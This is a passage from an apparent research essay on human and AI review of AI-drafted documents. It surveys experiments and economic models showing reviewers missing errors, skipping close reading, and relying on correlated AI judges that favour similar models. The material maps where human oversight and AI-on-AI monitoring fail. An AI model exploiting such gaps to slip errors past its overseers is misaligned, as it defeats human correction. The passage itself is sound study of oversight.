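Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians on drafts in which a missed error could kill someone, a far more serious risk than the embarrassment that usually follows an error in a job description. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the experiment, a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. They edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients before "sending" them.

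Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four faulty replies. One had a typo in the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the fault. On average, physicians missed the faults in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited it but left the fault in.

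Only five physicians flagged the reply about the child. The draft offered generic information about stomach viruses, and a physician could find the fault only by comparing the draft with the symptoms in the parent's message. The supplier report had the same kind of fault. The physicians had an easier task than the analyst, because they were trained to recognise the danger and both the message and the reply were short.

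Afterwards, 75 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90 percent that they were trustworthy. They were rating the drafts as a whole, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant errors. Some may have meant that the drafts were safe as long as a physician checked them. But 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply after checking it.

With 20 participants, each physician accounts for five percentage points, so the exact percentages mean little. More importantly, nobody in the experiment answered the messages without AI or checked a colleague's draft. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without AI. The results show that physician review was a weak safeguard in this simulation, but not whether the AI drafts made the physicians' own judgment worse.

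### Recruiters and the "falling asleep" result

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older experiment by Dell'Acqua, is often cited as evidence that people become careless when AI gets better. The AI recommended whether to interview a job candidate and did not write anything. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he had built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills.

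Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each on the candidate's mathematical ability. The first 12 were for practice, and the recruiters received feedback on them. One group worked without AI, and each of the others used a "perfect" AI, a "good" one that was right about 85 percent of the time or a "bad" one that was right about 75 percent of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was.

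Recruiters with the good AI followed its advice on about 74 percent of applications, against 53 percent for those with the bad AI. They spent 19 seconds per application, about the same as the 20 seconds spent by recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the bad AI, who had been warned that it was mediocre, slowed down to about 30 seconds. "Falling asleep" is therefore a misleading name for how recruiters with the good AI worked. The number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly between the groups.

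The effect on accuracy is weaker still. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 74.4 percent with the good AI and 75.4 percent with the bad AI. The one-point gap between the good and the bad AI could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's headline result uses a different measure, which also accounts for the recruiters' confidence, and on that measure the gap is borderline statistically significant.

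Collins makes two further objections. Recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed it. They lowered that accuracy by overruling it, so more effort might not have helped. The instructions also differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the good AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording alone could have made the second group more wary. Collins is more optimistic that the difference in time would hold up if the experiment were repeated. For document review, that difference suggests that people look longer when they expect to find errors.

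### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The managers and physicians had to process a draft whether they wanted one or not. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could choose whether to ask an AI for help. They call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 participants puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

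In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds of them had an on-screen chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to others. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

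That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Participants with no chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71 percent right when it had the correct answer and 31.5 percent right when it had the wrong one. The faulty chatbot therefore lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over all the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, including those where they never asked it.

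Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In an office, this would make it harder for a reviewer to know when to ask for help.

Participants worked under time pressure in one later experiment, and in the other they were paid for correct answers and got immediate feedback. The pattern persisted in both, which makes it less likely that participants followed the chatbot only because nothing was at stake. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them.

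Checking a report differs from solving a puzzle. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a participant who doubts the chatbot can work out the answer in a minute or two. The analyst could not have learned that the plant was closed by thinking harder about page 14. But a reviewer who knows the supplier has information that the AI lacks, an advantage nobody has on a puzzle about a bat and a ball.

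### Do human drafts get a better review?

Of these experiments, only the one by Wiles and colleagues makes a direct comparison, and it suggests that reviewers do about as badly with human drafts. The 41 percent should therefore not be read as damage done by AI. Experienced managers with four minutes per document miss many errors whether they think a person or an AI wrote it.

The comparison is limited, though, because Alex and ALEX-3 made exactly the same mistakes. Real human and AI drafts probably contain different kinds of mistakes. A tired colleague may leave a sentence unfinished or a column that does not add up, which gives a reviewer a reason to check the rest. An AI system can put a false claim in the middle of 20 tidy pages without any such warning sign. An experiment that changes only the label cannot show whether AI errors are harder to spot. To test that, researchers would have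 to plant real mistakes from both kinds of draft in otherwise similar documents.

The experiment also leaves out the attention a human writer gives a draft before anyone reviews it. Even if reviewers catch the same share of errors in both kinds of draft, more errors will get through in drafts that had more to begin with.

### From a timed test to a working day

The managers in the experiment had reason to look for mistakes. A week earlier, the researchers had given them a short document to check for errors, and the screen had tools for flagging problems. In an office, a reviewer may read dozens of sound reports before a bad one arrives, without being told that there are errors to find. If people look longer when they expect errors, as the recruiters seem to have done, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than the managers did in the experiment.

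Other differences suggest that reviewers in a real office would catch more errors. The managers were checking documents from an imaginary company, with no files to consult and no colleague to call. A finance director knows roughly what last year's travel budget was and would notice if a draft doubled it. The managers also stood to lose at most a few tickets in a prize draw for a mistake, while a person who signs a real budget faces consequences for its errors. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more, so the 41 percent could be too high or too low for any given office.

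The test also measures only what people find in documents they have opened. In daily work, the detection rate depends on how often they read closely as well as how much they notice. If a manager reads half of the incoming drafts, finds 41 percent of the errors in those and approves the rest unread, the overall detection rate is about 20 percent. The surveys in which workers admit to passing on unchecked work concern how often people read closely, and the experiments concern how much they notice when they do.

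These experiments also differ from workplace review in that nobody had to read a 20-page report, or to judge one from a summary as the department head did in the supplier case.

Some evidence from real clinics looks better than the simulation with physicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and those they used almost always needed editing. Errors in discarded drafts don't reach patients, but this protection may weaken as the drafts improve and clinicians use more of them. Frequent editing is only partly reassuring, because some physicians in the simulation edited the faulty replies and sent them with the fault still there.

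## Why do reviewers stop reading closely?

Close reading takes a reviewer's time on every document but helps only when the document contains a serious error. As AI drafts improve, a reviewer may sensibly stop reading closely while errors are still common enough for the organisation to want someone to catch them. People also overlook rare errors even when they are trying to find them, and some organisations seem to need a reviewer's signature more than a close reading. It is not yet clear how much each cause contributes.

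### When reading stops paying

A reviewer who thinks only of their own costs and benefits will read a document closely if

p × d × s × L > c

where:

- p is the chance that the document contains a serious error;
- d is the detection rate, here the chance that a close reading finds the error;
- s is the share of the loss that falls on the reviewer, for instance through a bad appraisal;
- L is the organisation's loss if the error gets through;
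- c is the cost of reading to the reviewer, mostly in time.

Suppose an error would cost the organisation £20,000, and the reviewer would bear a tenth of that loss. A close reading costs the reviewer £40 and finds half of all errors. If p is the probability that a document contains an error, a close reading is worth p × £1,000 to the reviewer, which is less than it costs when p is below 4 percent.

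Suppose a small improvement in the AI lowers p from 4.1 to 3.9 percent. At 4.1 percent the reviewer reads and misses half the errors, so the expected loss is 0.041 × 0.5 × £20,000, or £410 per document. At 3.9 percent the reviewer doesn't read, and the expected loss is 0.039 × £20,000, or £780. The organisation is worse off with the better AI, even though it saves £40 of reading time.

A large enough improvement reverses this. Once p falls below about 2 percent, the loss from unread documents is smaller than the original £410. But the organisation bears the whole loss, not a tenth of it, so close reading is still worth at least £40 to it until p falls to 0.4 percent. When p is between 0.4 and 4 percent, the organisation gains from close reading, but the reviewer has no selfish reason to do it.

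Many reviewers read out of professional pride, and few do this calculation, but people still seem to respond to the quantities in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. The economists Fahn and Li suggest why s tends to be small. Employers judge people on the documents they produce and mostly don't see the checking. The analyst's colleagues could see that the supplier report had arrived, but not whether the analyst had opened the auditor's letter.

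The sudden jump from £410 to £780 depends on the assumption that people either read closely or don't read at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets a worker choose how many minutes to check, with each extra minute less likely to turn up an error. The worker minimises total time, including the time that somebody later spends dealing with missed errors. Below a certain error rate, checking isn't worthwhile. That threshold is

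average minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes to clean up a missed error − minutes to fix one found in time)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it now takes 10 and cleaning it up later takes 600, the threshold is about 0.85 percent. If the AI makes errors more often than that, the worker checks until only 0.85 percent of documents still contain one. A better AI therefore never makes the results worse. It makes the work faster, but accuracy improves only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85 percent.

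This more comforting result holds only if the worker counts all 600 minutes lost to a missed error. If the worker counts only a tenth of them, the same formula gives a threshold of 10 percent. The worker must also know the error rate, but a reviewer who stops reading no longer learns about it. By Lijo's method, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent. For the 4 percent threshold, 74 error-free drafts would be enough.

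Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, which did switch abruptly between checking and not checking. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This is little evidence about people, who have more options, such as checking only the three figures that matter most. Different people will also stop checking at different error rates, so across a whole office, checking would probably decline gradually as errors became rarer.

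An employer could try to keep people reading by giving them more to lose. In the example, the reviewer's stake (s × L) has to be at least £2,000 when p is 4 percent, £8,000 when it is 1 percent and £80,000 when it is 0.1 percent. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct results, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the amount needed still rises without limit as p falls toward zero.

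Their proof builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises for managers in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A rational employer facing these costs might delay adopting a better AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Both analyses treat attention as something an employer has to buy, so they are less informative about reviewers who would be ashamed to sign something they hadn't read.

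### Approving what an informed subordinate proposes

Long before AI drafted workplace documents, economists had explained why a superior might approve proposals without examining them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to approve or reject, from real authority, actual control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever holds the relevant information.

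In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one of several projects, or none. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. If they choose his favourite, she can expect αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice serves her interests. Each can work to find out what the projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and he with probability e, and each extra bit of probability takes more effort than the last.

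If the superior learns what each project is worth, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, she approves his proposal, because her expected benefit from it, αB, is better than nothing and a project she picked blindly could be disastrous. He then has real authority, although she could have overruled him.

Each of them makes an effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it gains:

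- superior: (1 − αe) × B = marginal cost of raising E
- subordinate: (1 − E) × b = marginal cost of raising e

The superior gains less from informing herself when the subordinate is well informed and shares her interests. Suppose α, which measures how closely their interests align, is 0.8, and B is her benefit from her preferred project. If his chance of being informed rises from 50 to 95 percent, her marginal gain from informing herself falls from 0.60B to 0.24B. He makes more effort when she interferes less.

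When a supervisor has several subordinates, the effort of attending to one more proposal depends on how much attention she already gives the others. The more subordinates she has, the less she learns about each proposal, and the more often she approves one that she would have rejected had she looked into it. Similarly, when a decision is urgent and she trusts the subordinate enough, she does best to approve the proposal without checking it.

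Aghion and Tirole show that cursory review need not be simple negligence, because a firm can benefit from overloading its managers. Overloaded managers overrule their subordinates less often, and subordinates who expect to get their way work harder to find good projects. That benefit is presumably smaller when the subordinate's work consists of prompting an AI system.

AI also adds to the overload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 software changes a week for people to review, but notes that the figure does not measure how closely anyone reads them. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power can keep increasing the amount of AI work, while human oversight grows only as fast as people can supply it. The share of work that people can verify therefore tends towards zero in the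 long run, though an office can choose to commission fewer reports.

Wiles and colleagues use the same distinction to interpret their experiment on managers. But AI drafting removes one of the conditions that make it sensible to approve a proposal unread. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing says so, because recommending a project at random could hurt him too. An AI system will write 20 pages whether or not it has the relevant information. The director who approved the supplier report had no informed subordinate to rely on. The report's decisive claim came from the supplier's own brochure, so the supplier arguably had more real authority over its risk rating than anyone who signed the report.

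### Working less alongside a better AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model by replacing the superior's own research with an AI. The AI identifies the employer's best project with probability E, at no cost in effort, and otherwise recommends nothing. An employee can also investigate, and the employer decides in advance whether the employee or the AI has the final say. The employee's effort satisfies one of two conditions:

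- employee decides: (1 − βE) × b = marginal cost of effort
- AI decides: (1 − E) × b = marginal cost of effort

Here β is the fraction of b that the employee gets when the AI's choice goes ahead. A better AI reduces effort in both cases, but by less when the employee has the final say. With β at 0.5, improving the AI from E = 0.5 to E = 0.9 lowers the reward for effort from 0.75b to 0.55b if the employee decides, and from 0.5b to 0.1b if the AI does.

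The employer can lose from this improvement. In a simple case from Athey and colleagues, the AI decides and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. If α is 0.8, the employer gets 0.80B with a useless AI, about 0.69B with one that finds the answer 37.5 percent of the time, and 0.80B again at 75 percent, beyond which the employer gains. The employer's payoff falls and recovers as it does in the £20,000 example, but here the cause is a gradual loss of effort instead of a sudden decision to stop reading.

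Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may do better with an AI less reliable than the best available. An employer may even prefer an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid depending on them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they had the better AI, roughly as Athey and colleagues' model predicts.

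The model fits the analyst better than the department head. In its basic version, the AI never makes a wrong recommendation, so human effort matters only when the AI has no recommendation. The analyst similarly chose between researching the supplier and leaving that to the AI. The department head instead had to notice that a confidently worded sentence was false.

### Looking for errors without finding them

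A reviewer who reads may still miss the error, especially if errors are rare. In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, compares checking AI output with screening luggage at an airport. Screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it's easy to conclude that a rare threat isn't there. In the reading example, this means the detection rate d falls along with p, which gives reviewers another reason not to read. If d drops from 50 to 30 percent, the value of p below which reading isn't worthwhile rises from 4 to 6.7 percent.

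Readers also find a text more credible when it is easy to read, according to research Feigh cites. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in AI text, human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Fahn and Li point out that a long, polished and coherent memo used to be at least weak evidence that someone had put work into it. But an AI system can give a claim from a brochure the same polish as one from an auditor.

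Feigh uses *verification burden* to mean the time and mental energy that people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. Part of the burden is that checking has no clear end, whereas a writer usually knows when a draft is good enough for its purpose. A reviewer doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so finding nothing after an hour could mean that the report is sound or that the reviewer looked in the wrong places. Lijo's model provides a stopping point, but only for a reviewer who knows the error rate and how long errors take to find.

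Checking is also discouraging because a reviewer may work all afternoon, find nothing wrong, and, unlike a writer, have no new pages to show for it. A reviewer who does find a mistake has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research on AI suggestions in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified when fixing it took more work, so reviewers may leave some errors in place even after seeing them.

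In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about strategies that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline cases or learning where the AI tended to award points wrongly. These were small workshops about designing software for reviewers, so they show how participants felt about the work, not which strategy caught the most errors.

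### Losing the ability to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial systems. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on. Yet the operators are expected to take over in the unusual situations the system can't handle, which demand the most skill.

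*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts a version of this into a formula. Suppose people gain skill only from cases in which the AI fails, and lose it when they are not working on cases themselves. To keep skill constant, they must work on at least this share of all cases:

forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI failure rate + forgetting rate)

If the learning rate is ten times the forgetting rate, people have to work on half of the cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time, and on 91 percent when it fails 1 percent of the time. People surely learn something from checking correct output too, which weakens this effect, but the required share still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from a correct output as from a failure.

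Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and ask a person for approval along the way. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Over time, they also have fewer occasions to look for evidence, consider other views and build knowledge of the subject, and they begin to rely on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

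Approval fatigue and lost skill need different evidence. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but someone who has not analysed a supplier for two years will not. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting harm partly on self-reports and on early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that a department head gets worse at reading reports. Their slogan also fails to distinguish critical reading from doing the underlying work. Someone who reads AI drafts critically every week is still practising critical reading. The greater risk is losing the knowledge that comes from doing the work, such as how a real backup plant differs from one that exists only in a brochure.

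Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a complicated plan. An AI summary falls between the two. Readers can take as long as they like over it, but unlike search results, it may not lead them back to the sources.

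The loss can also affect a whole department. Tate and Yang warn that if expert reviewers resign, employers may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI text more and sign it off quickly. It is unclear where the next experts would then come from.

### When the signature is what matters

The explanations so far assume that the organisation wants someone to read the document, but it may not. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, customers and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. Following these procedures strictly could interfere with the work, so organisations let practice differ from them and avoid checking the difference too closely. For example, a school can show that its teachers are certified and its pupils are enrolled without showing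 what anyone learned.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system of controls and paid less attention to the quality of its work. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Such an auditor would approve of the supplier report because it had a named reviewer, a committee minute and a director's signature.

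The robo-signing affair fits this explanation quite well, because the courts required a sworn statement and Jeffrey Stephan's employer had a procedure for supplying one. But overload could also explain much of his behaviour, given how many documents he had to sign each day.

Formal structures can change how people work, however. Wiles and colleagues cite Meyer and Rowan to explain why the "AI employee" label seemed to affect only managers whose companies list AI agents on a chart. If that result holds up, practice followed a formal document instead of drifting away from it.

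### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that an office's records will show many approvals and few corrections. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one condition at a time, using documents with planted errors and recording how long people read.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reading doesn't pay the reviewer | Give the reviewer a larger share of the loss | Longer reading and more errors found |
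| Overload | Give each reviewer half as many documents | More time on each, and more rejections |
| Weak vigilance for rare errors | Plant errors more often | More of the errors found in the same reading time |
| Trust in fluent text | Put the same errors in polished and rough drafts | Fewer found in the polished drafts |
| Lost skill | Have some staff regularly do the work without AI | Those staff find more errors in the same time |
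| Sign-off kept for legitimacy | Show managers that their reviewers miss serious errors | No change while the records look complete |

Reading time is especially useful evidence of why reviewers stop reading closely. If they spend less time reading as the AI improves, they are probably choosing to review less carefully. Attention or skill is the more likely cause if they read for just as long but find a smaller share of the errors.

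MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that adding some friction to the review of AI text improved accuracy without taking much more time. This suggests reviewers can miss errors because of where they direct their attention, not only because they are unwilling to spend time. But a prompt that sends people to the right sentence also makes checking easier, so the result is consistent with reviewers having too little incentive to check closely.

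A well-known experiment is similarly ambiguous. Consultants who used AI for a task it handled badly were faster than those without it, but more often wrong. As Lijo notes, they may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged correctly that little was at stake for them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling some participants the true error rate and separately varying the stakes.

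The legitimacy explanation is the hardest to test, because an outside examiner who asks reviewers what page 14 means also gives them a selfish reason to read it. A better test is how the organisation responds when it learns that unread reports cost it an extra £370 each. If it was simply unaware of the problem, it should act. If it keeps the same reviewers, workload and deadlines and only adds another signature box, the sign-off probably serves some purpose other than catching errors.

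## Do more reviewers, human or AI, make the chain safer?

Extra reviewers usually find extra errors, but fewer than one would expect from the number of names on the record. In several experiments, pairs of people found more errors than individuals did, even when the second person put in less effort. The benefit shrinks when everyone relies on the same source, because nobody can find an error that an AI summary hides. Adding a second AI model also has limited benefit, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

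### What several readers should find

Suppose three people each find half of the errors in a report, and what one misses has no bearing on what the others miss. The second reader finds half of what the first left, and the third finds half of what remains, so together they find 87.5 percent. People reassured that "three people will look at it" are probably assuming something like this.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Errors found |
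|---|---|---|
| Three independent readers, each finding 50% | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 87.5% |
| Three readers who rely on each other, finding 50%, 25% and 12.5% | 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 | 67% |
| Three readers, with half the errors easy (90%) and half hard (10%) | average of 99.9% and 27.1% | 64% |
| Three independent readers of a summary that keeps 40% of the errors visible | 0.4 × 87.5% | 35% |
| Any number of readers of that summary | 0.4 × 100% | at most 40% |

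When readers rely on each other, the benefit of adding two more people falls from 37.5 points to 17. But diligent readers who never speak to each other can do just as badly if some errors are hard for everyone, because each reader finds nearly all of the easy errors and together they still miss most of the hard ones.

If the committee in the supplier case has six members, nine people handled the report or its summaries. If nine independent readers each had a 50 percent chance of noticing the false claim about the second plant, at least one would catch it 99.8 percent of the time. But only the analyst had the auditor's letter, so unless someone else happened to know about the closure, the other eight did not improve the chance of catching the error. Giving one more person the folder would have helped more than adding twenty committee members.

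### When people know that someone else is checking

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, looked for it in routine error-checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that they found people spent less time on a document and missed more errors when they checked it after a highly reliable colleague, but did not reduce their effort when they followed a less reliable one.

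In an earlier study by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the checking with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, individually found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the partners did no better than one person.

If each partner found 25 percent fewer failures than a person working alone, that would not normally explain why pairs did no better than individuals. If one person finds half of the failures, two people who each find 37.5 percent should find 61 percent between them, provided their misses are independent. Unless the solo participants were finding nearly 90 percent, the partners probably also tended to miss the same failures. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as well as people working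 alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

Cymek's 2024 experiments are more encouraging. Participants searched 320 noisy images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a letter E that rarely appeared. In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's findings. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected from two people searching independently.

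In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were always right until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped appearing although there were still letters to find. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant. In the last quarter, pairs still found 67 percent of the letters, compared with 36 percent for individuals.

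Cymek combined the results of two people afterwards, so these pairs never worked together. The groups were also small, with about 20 people each, and finding a letter E takes no subject knowledge. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that people always stop trying once they have a partner.

A larger experiment also suggests keeping reviewers apart. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to look for misrouted trains. They were more accurate when they checked independently than together, and better at matching one piece of information against another than at analysing a situation.

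In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using a simple flight simulator with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen were always correct. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either number. The second person also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, which may partly explain the result, but department heads also have other work to do.

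Skitka's pairs may have differed from Cymek's because they shared one screen and relied on the same aid for prompts. When the aid gave none, nothing prompted either person to look. An AI summary could have the same effect on a committee.

In Skitka's experiment, telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Participants who learned in advance about the typical errors people make with such aids followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, against 3.84 with normal training), but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce.

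### Checking after a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. Others believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The researchers scripted these marks so the robot appeared to find 91 of the 96 defects and to miss five, all of them in the last quarter of the session.

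People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups took about the same time, examined about the same area of each board, and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot were looking without really taking in what they saw. If so, records of how long people spent reviewing would not have revealed the problem. The difference in defects found is only just statistically significant, apparently on a test that considered only whether the robot made people worse, so it needs replication.

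The experiment is also evidence for using a machine checker. People working alone found about 80 percent of the 96 defects and missed about 19. If nobody removed a correct mark, the robot and the person together missed 1.7. A person who stayed as alert as those working alone would have cut that to 0.8. Working with the robot made people worse at catching its mistakes, but the two together still inspected the boards far better than a person alone.

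Skitka found the same trade-off in a separate experiment with 80 students. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without one to 84. But students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much worse the errors it misses are than the ones it catches. In the supplier case, an AI checker that removed fifty typing errors but left the analyst feeling safe about page 14 would have done more harm than good.

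### Why a second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated weaker models.

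Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the questions. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say they cannot show that similarity causes the higher marks.

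Later work suggests that the favouritism persists, though it isn't always large. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found only modest leniency when Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged answers from their own model families. Hiding the author's name removed only about 8 percent of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

Researchers often describe how much a panel of models is worth by its *effective size*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

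effective size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the judges fail on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

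Kohli's measure is much higher for human annotators, at 5.8. But the correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies didn't seem to help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

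These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors a second model would catch. If two models are each wrong 8 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60 percent. The second model would therefore catch about 40 percent of the first one's errors, while an independent model of the same quality would catch 92 percent. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a report, so the figure for documents could be quite different.

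Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't always improve decisions. Hossain and colleagues raised their panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five smaller open models to six frontier ones. On the main test, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71 percent against 68.

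Even a different type of AI may miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions, and found that their errors were correlated too.

### The case for an AI checker

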